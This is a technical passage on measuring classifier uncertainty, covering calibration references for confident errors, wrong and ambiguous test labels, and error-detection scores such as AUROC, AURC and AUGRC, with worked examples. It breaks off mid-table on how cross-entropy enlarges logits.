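The same arithmetic applies to the sperm classifier described earlier, which misclassified 125 of the 1,974 images it accepted at a confidence threshold of 0.80. If every accepted image had a confidence of exactly 0.80, a calibrated model would have made about 395 errors. The classifier's actual error rate was 6.3%, which a calibrated model would have at a mean confidence of 0.937. The 125 errors therefore show overconfidence only if the accepted images had a higher mean confidence than that. The errors are a problem for the laboratory even if the model is calibrated, but it would then need a higher threshold or a more accurate model, because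 correcting the probabilities would not help.

### The same reference for entropy

For entropy, each test input counts in proportion to its chance of being an error. If input $i$ has confidence $c_i$ and predictive entropy $H_i$, the mean entropy of errors under perfect calibration is

$$\bar H_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{\sum_i (1-c_i)\,H_i}{\sum_i (1-c_i)}$$

In the example above, suppose there are ten classes and each prediction spreads its remaining probability evenly over the other nine. The entropies at the three levels are then 0.08, 0.94 and 1.79 nats, and the reference is 1.17 nats. The overconfident model's errors have a mean entropy of 0.95 nats and a median of 0.94 nats. The calibrated model's errors have the same median, although the overconfident model makes three times as many confident errors.

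A cumulative entropy curve with the same weights $1-c_i$ gives a reference for the whole distribution. If the curve for the actual errors lies above the reference at low entropies, the model makes more confident errors than it should.

Simulation gives the same reference together with its random spread:

1. For each test input, draw a label at random from the model's own predicted distribution.
2. Count the input as an error if the drawn label differs from the predicted class.
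3. Compute the median entropy of these simulated errors, the share below 0.08 nats, or any other figure of interest.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and see where the figure for the real errors falls among the simulated ones.

With an approximate Bayesian network, both the predicted class and the drawn labels come from the averaged distribution. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a closely related method, consistency resampling. It resamples the predictions with replacement, then draws labels from a calibration map, which gives the expected accuracy at each confidence. The p-value is the share of simulated values at least as extreme as the real one. Lane warns that with a large enough test set, the test will always reject perfect calibration, because no real model is perfectly calibrated. The number of excess errors is therefore more informative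 than the p-value.

The entropy reference requires a stronger assumption than the confidence reference. Lane distinguishes three kinds of calibration. Confidence calibration concerns only the probability of the predicted class, class-wise calibration concerns the probability of each class separately, and multiclass calibration requires the whole vector of probabilities to be right at once. Confidence calibration is enough for the expected errors in the table above. The entropy reference also requires errors to be equally common among predictions with the same confidence but different entropies, which multiclass calibration guarantees.

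For example, suppose a model makes 100 ten-class predictions, each with a confidence of 0.6. Half of them put the remaining 0.4 on one other class, which gives an entropy of 0.67, and half spread it evenly over the other nine, which gives 1.55. Under multiclass calibration, each half contains 20 errors, and the mean entropy of the errors is 1.11. If 30 of the errors fall in the first half and 10 in the second, the model still gets 60 of the 100 right, so its confidence is calibrated, but the mean entropy of its errors is only 0.89. A tester would wrongly conclude that the model was too confident in its predicted class. With two classes, confidence determines entropy, so this mistake cannot occur.

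*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) defines a perfectly calibrated classifier as one whose probabilities equal the long-run class frequencies, and points out that no finite test can establish this. The usual calibration tests average over groups of similar predictions, so they can't confirm calibration for individual inputs. A model can pass while overconfident on some inputs in a group and underconfident on others.

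### Why maximum entropy is the wrong target

The errors of IAD, Tsiligkaridis's Dirichlet network, had a median entropy of 2.30 nats on Fashion-MNIST, the maximum for ten classes. Tsiligkaridis presents this as a drastic improvement over the other methods. But a calibrated network's uniform predictions should be right one time in ten. If all 940 of IAD's errors had uniform predictions, IAD would also need about 104 correct uniform predictions to be calibrated. It would then have to be certain and right on the remaining 8,956 images, which is hardly possible because some shirts look like coats.

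A network whose uniform predictions were always wrong would not be calibrated either. Its first choice would never be right, so picking at random from the other nine classes would raise its accuracy from zero to one in nine.

Many wrong predictions should have only moderate entropy. If an image is equally likely to show a shirt or a coat, the right prediction gives each a probability of 0.5. That prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats and will be wrong half the time. Raising the entropy to 2.30 would make a sandal as probable as a coat. The standard network's median entropy of 0.67 on its Fashion-MNIST errors is therefore not too low in itself, and judging it requires the confidences of all 10,000 predictions.

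For IAD, we also need the number of correct predictions with equally high entropy, which is missing. At least half of its errors, or 470, have an entropy that rounds to 2.30, which implies a confidence between 0.10 and 0.14. A calibrated network with 470 errors in this range would also have between 52 and 76 correct predictions there. If IAD had 60, its near-uniform predictions would be about right. If it had 470, it would be correct half the time at a confidence of 0.14 or less, which would make it severely underconfident.

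The same test applies to the published band of predictions with at least 95% of maximum entropy. This band contains 63% of IAD's errors, about 592, with confidences of at most 0.27. If IAD were calibrated, the band would also contain between 66 and 219 correct predictions, but Tsiligkaridis reports only the share of errors. The median entropy of correct predictions is 0.20, so half of the 9,060 correct predictions had low entropy, but we can't tell from the median how many of the other half fall in the band.

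There is still a case for more uncertainty than the calibrated amount when training data are scarce. Grefsrud and colleagues illustrate this with a two-class problem without input features. After $N$ observations, $s$ of them from class 1, their estimate of the probability of class 1 is

$$\frac{s + \alpha}{N + 2\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of a prior that favours neither class. With $\alpha = 0$ the estimate is unbiased, but a single observation of class 1 gives that class a probability of 1. With $\alpha = 1$ the probability is 2/3. A larger $\alpha$ pulls the estimate further towards 0.5, which reduces high-confidence errors at the cost of perfect calibration. The effect of the prior fades as data accumulate, so the argument applies to inputs unlike most of the training data, and does not justify high entropy on ordinary test errors.

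### Test labels that are wrong

The reference assumes that the test labels are right. If a network correctly identifies a frog with a confidence of 0.99 but the test set labels the picture as a cat, the tester records a confident error. Better uncertainty estimates cannot fix such an error, and the network's confidence should not be lowered to avoid it.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets. They trained a network on each image set, selected the images whose labels its probabilities most strongly contradicted, and showed each one to five crowd workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers saw the labelled class in the picture. Their figures are lower bounds because they checked only these images.

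ImageNet's labels have since been checked more thoroughly. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the 50,000 validation images from scratch and draw a box around every object that a viewer notices immediately. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared this relabelling with an earlier one, ReaL, and also examined CIFAR-10, where about 50 people had labelled each test image. Guo counted a CIFAR-10 label as wrong if another class received the most votes.

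| Test set | Checked by | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Northcutt and colleagues | 0.15% (15 images) |
| CIFAR-10 | Northcutt and colleagues | 0.54% (54 images) |
| CIFAR-10 | Guo, from human votes | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Northcutt and colleagues | 5.85% (585 images) |
| ImageNet validation | Northcutt and colleagues | 5.83% (2,916 images) |
| ImageNet validation | Volkov and colleagues | about 12% |
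| ImageNet validation | Guo, from ReaL | 15.7% |

The ImageNet estimates differ partly because people disagree about what counts as wrong. Guo found that the two relabellings agreed on whether the original label was correct for only 86% of images. The 12% estimate from Volkov and colleagues also includes the 3.8% of images that show no object from the 1,000 classes, for which every possible answer is wrong.

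Even a low rate of label errors matters, because confident errors are rare. In the 1,000-prediction example, the overconfident model made 16 more errors than it should have on the 800 images it classified at 0.99 confidence. If 2% of those images were mislabeled and the model had predicted the true class each time, the wrong labels would account for all 16. At ImageNet's label error rates, there could be several times as many wrong labels as the 8 expected errors.

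Wrong labels are also much more common among errors than among all test images. In Guo's study, 11.1% of all ImageNet test images had wrong labels, compared with 28% of the images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The share was 18% for AlexNet, an older and weaker network, and 42% for the most accurate of 66 classifiers. Guo also ranked the images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave to the label. Among the 3.8% with the lowest average, where the apparent errors were most confident, 58% had wrong labels.

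CIFAR-10 has fewer wrong labels, but they are concentrated in the same way. For networks with 92% to 94.5% accuracy, Guo found that between 5.0% and 6.5% of errors were on images with wrong labels. That is 30 to 39 images for a network with 94% accuracy, which could be a large part of its errors above 0.99 confidence. But when Northcutt and colleagues checked the 275 CIFAR-10 images they had flagged, 221 of the labels were correct. A tester therefore can't dismiss a confident error as a labelling mistake without looking at the image.

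A network's answer can be wrong even when the original label is also wrong. Volkov and colleagues tested models on the 4,150 images that show at least one ImageNet object but not the one on the original label. EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, correctly named an object in about a third of them. On the rest it was wrong, sometimes repeating the wrong original label.

Wrong labels can also hide errors, because a prediction that matches a wrong label is scored as correct. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks were more likely than smaller ones to reproduce the original wrong labels, and less likely to give the corrected ones. A tester who rechecks only the scored errors will remove the false errors but miss the hidden ones, which makes the network look better than it is. To guard against this, the tester can also recheck a random sample of confident predictions that were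 scored as correct.

The variational network on MNIST described earlier made 14 confident errors on the 10,000 test images, and Northcutt and colleagues found 15 wrong labels in the same test set. Checking whether these are the same images would be quick and would show whether the network is at fault.

### Images that people label differently

Some images have no single right label. Of the 54 CIFAR-10 images that Northcutt and colleagues counted as wrongly labelled, only 18 had a clear replacement. For another 32, the five workers who reviewed each image reached no majority. In ImageNet, Volkov and colleagues found objects from more than one class in 33.3% of images, and note that the original label usually depends on the search query that retrieved the picture. A network that names another object in the scene is scored as wrong.

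*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday et al., 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, which records the full distribution of human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image and so makes it possible to measure ambiguity. The votes that Guo used come from this dataset. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) uses the same votes to show that ambiguity matters more as networks improve, since people were more uncertain about the images that more accurate classifiers got wrong.

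Suppose that 70% of people call an image a cat and 30% call it a dog. The best prediction is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, which has an entropy of 0.61 nats. Suppose also that a network predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.99 on 50 such images. If the test labels come from a majority vote, all 50 predictions are correct and the network looks slightly underconfident. If each label comes from one randomly chosen person, the network makes about 15 errors, whereas a calibrated network would average 0.5 at that confidence. The excess is close to the 16 errors in the earlier example, but here it reflects real overconfidence, while the earlier excess came from wrong labels.

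Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, created this situation with artificial data. They generated three clusters of points, and in the middle one the true label was class 1 for 70% of points and class 2 for 30%. They trained a small network on majority labels and then adjusted its confidence with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one fitted number. This reduced the calibration error from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority labels, but increased it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the true distribution.

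The effect also appeared on real votes. For a ResNet-50 with 97.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues obtained a temperature of 2.03 from majority labels and 3.18 from the full distribution of votes, where a higher temperature means lower confidence. The calibration error against the votes was 4.29% at the lower temperature and 1.51% at the higher one. A network can thus be well calibrated on ordinary labels and still be overconfident about what a randomly chosen person would answer.

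How common such images are depends on the definition. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compared eight pretrained networks with the human votes in CIFAR-10H and in FER+, a set of faces labelled with emotions. On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images, all eight networks predicted the same class while the people disagreed with one another. This overstates the problem because a single dissenting vote out of about 51 counts as disagreement. If each person had a 1% chance of a slip, about 40% of clear images would get at least one dissenting vote. The average entropy of the votes was only 7.5% of the maximum, or 0.17 nats, and the networks were wrong on just 8 of these 5,044 images.

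FER+ images are more ambiguous, with an average vote entropy of 0.51 nats. On 1,195 of them, the networks agreed with one another while people disagreed, and the networks' shared answer was wrong on 103 (8.6%). Averaging the eight networks' class choices would not reveal this ambiguity. The individual networks' uncertainty scores did only a little better. Their rank correlations with human disagreement were between 0.41 and 0.55 on FER+ and between 0.24 and 0.35 on CIFAR-10H.

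Human votes are a better reference than a single label only if people disagree because the image is ambiguous. Volkov and colleagues describe a photograph that ImageNet labels a Saharan horned viper. They traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and found that it shows a sidewinder, which non-experts can hardly tell from the viper. Non-experts might well split their votes on this picture, but it has one correct label, so a network that is 99% confident in "sidewinder" is not overconfident. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that adjusting a model towards agreement among annotators can worsen its calibration to the true label. For two-class problems, the paper proposes estimating the annotators' error rates from the pattern of their answers. This requires at least three informative annotators, or two if the inputs are also grouped by score, and their mistakes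 must be independent given the true label. People who confuse the same two snakes for the same reason would violate the independence condition, and the tester would need an expert.

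## Scoring how well uncertainty separates errors from correct predictions

When a user can set a separate confidence threshold for each network, the size of the confidences matters less than whether errors get lower confidence than correct predictions. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* turned this separation into a task that can be scored. Hendrycks and Gimpel labeled each test prediction of a trained classifier as correct or wrong, then measured how well the classifier's softmax confidence separated the two groups, with no further training.

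| Test set | Test error (%) | Mean confidence on errors (%) | AUROC (%) | AUPR for errors (%) | AUPR of a random score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.69 | 86 | 97 | 48 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96 | 80 | 93 | 43 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7 | 66 | 87 | 62 | 21 |
| IMDB film reviews | 11.9 | 74 | 82 | 36 | 12 |

The MNIST network had a mean confidence of 86% on its errors, yet it ranked them well, with an AUROC of 97%.

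### AUROC, false positive rate and precision–recall

AUROC for errors is the chance that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random error, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{correct}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{correct}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 when every error has lower confidence than every correct prediction. The curve plots the share of correct predictions accepted (the true positive rate) against the share of errors accepted (the false positive rate) as the confidence threshold for accepting a prediction falls.

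If ten predictions are sorted from most to least confident and the only errors are at ranks 3 and 9, there are 16 pairs of one correct prediction and one error. Two correct predictions rank above the error at rank 3, and seven rank above the error at rank 9, so AUROC is 9/16, or 0.56. This is barely better than chance, mostly because of the error at rank 3.

Many papers also report the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95), which is one point on the same curve. It is the share of errors accepted when the threshold is just low enough to accept 95% of the correct predictions. In the list, 95% of the eight correct predictions is 7.6, so the threshold has to accept all eight. It then also accepts both errors, which makes FPR95 100%. If seven of the eight were enough, FPR95 would be 50%. FPR95 therefore depends heavily on the least confident correct predictions.

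The phrase's meaning also depends on which group a paper calls positive. If errors are the positive class, it means the share of correct predictions that a system rejects to catch 95% of errors. For the list, that share is 75%, because catching the error at rank 3 means rejecting six of the eight correct predictions. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR) for errors measures how well a reviewer would find errors by checking predictions from least to most confident. Precision is the share of reviewed predictions that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors found. In the list, the errors are the second and eighth predictions reviewed, with precisions of 1/2 and 2/8, for an average of 0.375. A random order would give about 0.2, the error rate. Because AUPR depends on the error rate, it is hard to compare across networks. In the table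 above, CIFAR-100 has the highest AUPR of the image sets and the lowest AUROC. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, note that AUPR for errors is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier still makes many errors.

### The risk-coverage curve and the areas under it

AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR describe the ranking. A system that abstains also has an error rate on the predictions it accepts, and that depends on both the ranking and the classifier's accuracy. Suppose the system accepts the $k$ most confident of $N$ predictions, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the prediction at rank $i$ is wrong and 0 otherwise. Its coverage is $k/N$ and its selective risk is

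$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

The risk-coverage curve plots $R_k$ against $k/N$, and AURC is the area under it, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k R_k$. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as an estimate of the expected selective risk of a system whose target coverage is chosen uniformly at random.

Even a perfect ranking has a positive AURC if the classifier makes errors, because those errors must be included at high coverage. Excess AURC subtracts this unavoidable part, which is the AURC the same predictions would have if all the errors were ranked last.

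*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposed using the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) instead. Generalized risk divides the number of accepted errors by all $N$ inputs rather than the $k$ accepted ones, so it is the probability that an input is both misclassified and accepted. AUGRC averages this probability over all coverages.

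| Rank | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk, best ranking | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | correct | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | **wrong** | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | correct | 0.4 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | correct | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | correct | 0.6 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 7 | correct | 0.7 | 0.143 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | correct | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.1 |
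| 9 | **wrong** | 0.9 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.2 |
| 10 | correct | 1.0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.2 |
| Average | | | **0.164** | **0.031** | **0.10** |

The averages are the AURC, the best possible AURC and the AUGRC. Excess AURC is 0.164 − 0.031 = 0.133. A random ranking would have an expected AURC of 0.2, the error rate, so this ranking achieves only a small part of the reduction that a perfect ranking would.

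| Score | Value for the list | Question |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.56 | How often does a correct prediction have higher confidence than an error? |
| FPR95 | 1.00 | What share of errors passes if the system keeps 95% of its correct predictions? |
| AURC | 0.164 | What is the error rate on accepted predictions, averaged over coverages? |
| Excess AURC | 0.133 | How much of that average could a better ranking remove? |
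| AUGRC | 0.10 | What share of all inputs become accepted errors, averaged over coverages? |

### Good calibration with poor separation, and the reverse

*What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) illustrates the difference with two imaginary models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong.

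| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.4 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| AURC | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Excess AURC | 0.05 | 0 |
| AUGRC | 0.025 | 0.18 |
| Share of predictions accepted with no errors | 0 | 40% |

An investor who follows model B's advice but ignores every prediction with a confidence of 0.4 never loses money. Model A offers many more trades, but each carries a 5% risk, and no confidence threshold can reduce that risk because all of model A's confidences are equal. Model A scores better on calibration error, AURC and AUGRC, while model B scores better on AUROC and excess AURC. Galil and colleagues point out that calibration matters for a weather forecaster, who has to give a probability every day and gains nothing from the ability to abstain.

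In real networks, too, uncertainty can separate errors from correct predictions better while calibration gets worse. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, trained two small transformers to label single cells as normal or abnormal and averaged their probabilities. The average had about half the AURC of the better network (0.0022 against 0.0045), and its AURC was lower in all five folds of a cross-validation. Its calibration error was higher, at 0.034 against 0.025. They found no significant difference in accuracy.

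Albzour and Lam attribute the improvement in ranking to averaging, which lowers the confidence of errors that only one network makes. Averaging also lowers the confidence of many correct predictions, which can worsen calibration when the individual networks are already calibrated. A laboratory that refers the least confident cells to a specialist would prefer the average, but would need to recalibrate it first if the specialist also reads the confidence as a probability.

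### Methods that change the classifier

AUROC compares two uncertainty scores fairly if both come from the same trained network, because both are then tested on the same errors. Methods such as dropout, variational inference and Dirichlet losses also change the predictions, so each method's AUROC is computed on a different set of errors.

The ten-prediction list shows how this can mislead. Suppose a new training method leaves every confidence unchanged but turns the correct prediction at rank 10 into an error. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, but AUROC rises from 0.56 to 0.76 because the new error has the lowest confidence and is easy to detect. Excess AURC also improves, from 0.133 to 0.109. AURC worsens from 0.164 to 0.174, and AUGRC worsens from 0.10 to 0.11.

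Jaeger and colleagues found a case where AUROC and AURC favor different methods. ConfidNet is an extra network that learns to estimate the probability of the true class. Its original publication reported a higher AUROC than the averaged softmax of Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this, but found that dropout also made the classifier more accurate. Dropout had the lower (better) AURC on both datasets, although the difference on CIFAR-10 was tiny (0.0052 against 0.0053).

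The same effect could apply to IAD, Tsiligkaridis's Dirichlet network. On Fashion-MNIST, it had a slightly higher AUROC than the standard network but had made more errors in the earlier run. If the error counts were the same in the later run, AUGRC would be about 0.0112 for IAD and 0.0101 for the standard network, so IAD would score worse despite its better ranking.

Galil and colleagues defend AUROC against this objection, arguing that the artificial example is unrealistic because a real network that changes its prediction will also change its confidence. They add that a network with perfectly ranked errors is more useful to someone who can abstain, even if it makes more errors. Across the 523 ImageNet classifiers they tested, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, so inaccurate networks did not systematically score higher. This is good evidence that the problem does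 not arise on average, but it can still arise for a given pair of networks, as ConfidNet shows. Reporting accuracy beside AUROC makes such cases visible.

Jaeger and colleagues also criticise the choice of test data. Most studies of error detection test on images from the same source as the training images, although they are usually motivated by failures on unfamiliar inputs. Studies of out-of-distribution detection use unfamiliar inputs, but they typically measure whether a score identifies them as unfamiliar, not whether the classifier gets them wrong. A classifier trained on some breeds of ape may correctly label a breed it has never seen. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would reject that correct answer and accept any error on a familiar breed. High entropy on classes left out of training, which Mitros and Mac Namee measured for Bayesian networks, is therefore weak evidence about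 misclassifications.

### The dispute over AURC and AUGRC

Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main score for error detection because it combines accuracy and ranking in one number. Two years later, Traub and colleagues, including three of the same four researchers (Jaeger, Lüth and Bungert), argued for replacing AURC.

One complaint about AURC is that a more accurate network has a lower AURC even if its ranking is no better. Excess AURC was meant to fix this but does so only partly. For a network with accuracy $a$ and the same confidence on every input, excess AURC is approximately $-a \ln a$. Galil and colleagues compare two such networks, with accuracies of 20% and 80%. Neither can rank its predictions, but their excess AURCs are about 0.32 and 0.18. For such a network with 95% accuracy, the value is about 0.05.

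*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of matching molecules to mass spectra, therefore divides excess AURC by the excess AURC of a random ranking. This relative AURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one, whatever the model's accuracy. It is 0.79 for the ten-prediction list.

Traub and colleagues have a more basic objection, which rescaling does not fix: AURC gives too much weight to the most confident errors. An error at rank $t$ adds

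$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=t}^{N}\frac{1}{k} \;\text{ to AURC, and }\; \frac{N-t+1}{N^2} \;\text{ to AUGRC.}$$

With 10,000 predictions, an error at rank 1 adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error at rank 5,000, but only twice as much to AUGRC. As a result, AURC can improve when the ranking gets worse. Moving the two errors in the ten-prediction list shows this:

| Ranks of the errors | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
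|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 9 | 0.56 | 0.164 | 0.133 | 0.10 |
| 5 and 7 | 0.56 | 0.132 | 0.101 | 0.10 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.118 | 0.11 |

With errors at ranks 5 and 6, AUROC is no better than chance, yet AURC is lower than with errors at 3 and 9.

For a test set of reasonable size, AUGRC follows from accuracy $a$ and AUROC alone:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

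The formula gives 0.09 for the list instead of 0.10 because it takes the area under straight lines between the points, not a plain average. The gap is the error rate divided by $2N$, so it is negligible for large test sets. The main argument for AUGRC is that improving either accuracy or AUROC while the other stays fixed always lowers it. But because it also depends on accuracy, it does not isolate ranking. For a classifier with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.93, raising accuracy by one percentage point lowers AUGRC about as much as raising AUROC by 2.4 points.

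Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and switching the metric from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. Under both metrics, the ranking was stable across 500 resampled versions of each test set, so chance variation in the test images does not explain the change.

On CIFAR-10, DeepGamblers, which trains a network with an option to abstain, had better accuracy and ranking than Monte Carlo dropout scored by entropy, but a worse AURC. The cause was a handful of its 446 errors, four of which fell within roughly the most confident 27% of predictions. The images behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. A few bad labels can therefore determine the result of an AURC comparison, so it helps to check those images first.

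For a tester looking for confident errors, though, AURC's heavy weight on high ranks is partly an advantage, because AUGRC barely changes when a few errors move from the middle of the ranking to the top. Counting the errors above a confidence of 0.99 and comparing the count with the calibrated reference is more direct than either area.

Researchers have not settled on one score. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee a better accuracy-coverage curve, so methods tuned for AUROC may do worse at abstaining. Shin and Kim use excess AURC as their main score, AUGRC as a second score that they consider harder to game, and AUROC only as a check.

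Galil and colleagues think the right score depends on the task, and show that an average such as AURC can hide what a user needs. On ImageNet, the convolutional network EfficientNet-V2-XL has better accuracy and AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). But EfficientNet never exceeds 95% accuracy on the images it accepts, whatever the threshold, while the transformer exceeds 95% whenever it accepts less than half of the images. Of the two, only the transformer suits a user who needs that accuracy.

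### Too few errors

When correct predictions are plentiful, the precision of AUROC depends almost entirely on the number of errors. AUROC is the average, over errors, of the share of correct predictions with higher confidence than the error. In the ten-prediction list, the shares are 2/8 and 7/8, which average 0.56. If the shares have a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval is about ±2.3 percentage points for the 169 errors that Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST network made, and about ±1.1 for 708 errors.

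The classifier in *ShiftGuard* made 708 errors on the CIFAR-10 test set. AUROC was 0.9230 for confidence, 0.9233 for entropy and 0.9235 for a fitted combination of the two, differences too small to matter. Adding a third signal, the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class, lowered AUROC to 0.8814. This is a real drop for this network, but the experiment used only one training run.

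Two scores computed on the same network share the same errors, so their difference is more precise than either score alone. The tester can estimate this precision by resampling the test images with replacement, recomputing both scores on each resample and measuring the spread of the differences. This spread does not include variation between training runs, which requires training each network several times to measure.

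Scores that depend on a single image call for particular caution. Albzour and Lam report that their averaged network made no errors on its most confident 72.8% of predictions, compared with 18.3% for the single network. Although the dataset has 917 images, each figure depends only on where the most confident error ranks. If that image were mislabelled, the figure could change completely.

Small samples also limit the choice of a threshold. *ShiftGuard* accepts a threshold only if a statistical upper bound on the error rate of accepted images stays below a target. The bound accounts for the 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size considered. Certifying a 5% error rate therefore takes at least 171 accepted images with no errors, and more if there are any. With 250 labelled images, no threshold for the feature distance or the three-signal combination met the target. With 1,000 images,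 entropy accepted 84.8% of the test set with an actual error rate of 2.05%.

### Confidences that round to 1

Rounding can erase the ranking of confident predictions. In the usual 32-bit format, the largest numbers below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. If the gap between the two largest logits is more than about 17, the computed softmax confidence rounds to exactly 1. A correct prediction with a gap of 40 and an error with a gap of 20 then have the same confidence.

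Jaeger and colleagues discovered the problem when they stored logits in 16-bit format to save disk space and the ranking scores dropped. They then found that 32-bit numbers were also affected. The table shows their results for a vision transformer with 98.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Precision | Confidences rounded to 1 | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92.2% | 69.3 | 0.0076 |
| 32-bit | 81.8% | 85.9 | 0.0035 |
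| 64-bit | 1.9% | 94.9 | 0.00095 |

The predictions are the same in every row, so only the rounding differs. The convolutional network in the same study was much less confident, with only 1.5% of its confidences rounding to 1 in 32-bit, and its AUROC was 93.7 in both 32-bit and 64-bit. In 32-bit, the transformer therefore seems to rank its errors much worse than the convolutional network, when it actually ranks them slightly better. This fault could affect any comparison in which one network is far more confident than another.

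The fix is to convert the logits to 64-bit before applying the softmax. Converting the probabilities afterwards does not recover the lost information, so a tester needs the saved logits. Jaeger and colleagues also suggest temperature scaling before the softmax, which shrinks the differences between logits. With more than two classes, however, temperature scaling can change how predictions rank by confidence. Galil and colleagues found that it raised the AUROC of most ImageNet classifiers, but tended to lower the AUROC when the fitted temperature was above 1. Conversion to 64-bit is therefore better for a tester who wants to measure the unmodified network.

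Code that computes AURC also has to handle ties carefully. Jaeger and colleagues found that one published implementation treated tied predictions as separate steps, so the result depended on the order of the images in the file. Another implementation set the risk to zero below the lowest coverage on the curve, which gave an unfair advantage to methods with many ties at the highest confidence. *ShiftGuard* averages the risk over all possible orders of the tied predictions.

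Even without ties, papers compute the area differently. For the ten-prediction list, the plain average gives 0.164, and joining the points with straight lines gives 0.154. Albzour and Lam's convention divides the straight-line area by the width of the coverage range, which gives 0.171. AURC values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula, and this matters most for small test sets.

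### Choosing a score by use

All the scores above count every error equally. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves that two systems can have identical AURC and excess AURC even if one makes its costly errors with much higher confidence. In the ten-prediction list, suppose one error has a cost of 10 and the other a cost of 1. AURC is 0.164 whichever error is the costly one. The average cost per input, computed like AUGRC but with each error weighted by its cost, is 0.82 if the costly error is at rank 3 and 0.28 if it is at rank 9. The cost-weighted score is the appropriate one for a test that can miss severe disease.

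| Use | Score |
|---|---|
| Comparing several uncertainty scores from one trained network | AUROC |
| Comparing networks with different accuracies, no threshold chosen yet | AUGRC or AURC, with accuracy and AUROC beside it |
| The system must stay below a given error rate | Coverage at that error rate |
| Reviewers can check only a given share of inputs | Selective risk at the matching coverage |
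| People read the confidence as a probability, or the system cannot abstain | Calibration error and negative log-likelihood |
| Some errors cost more than others | Average cost of accepted errors |
| Looking for confident errors | Number of errors above a high confidence, against the calibrated reference |

For any of these scores:

- Compute the softmax from 64-bit logits, and say how the code handles ties.
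- Report the number of errors, and an interval from resampling the test images.
- Choose thresholds on labelled data that are separate from the test set.
- Check the labels of the most confident errors before drawing conclusions from AURC or from a count of confident errors.

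## Why standard networks grow confident in their errors

The loss function is the most studied cause of confident errors in standard networks. Higher confidence continues to lower the cross-entropy loss even after a network classifies every training example correctly, and the network also becomes more confident on test inputs that it misclassifies. Wrong training labels and misleading image features can produce errors that look the same but need different remedies.

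### How cross-entropy enlarges the logits

For a single training example, the cross-entropy loss is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network assigns to the labelled class. Most training uses one-hot labels, which give the labelled class a target probability of 1 and every other class 0. A prediction is correct once the labelled class has the largest logit, but the loss is 0 only when $p_y = 1$. The softmax never reaches 1 for finite logits, so some loss always remains, and the optimiser can reduce it by making the logits larger.

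Multiplying the logits (2, 1, 0) by 3 shows the effect:

| Logits | Class probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Loss if the first class is right | Loss if the second class is right |
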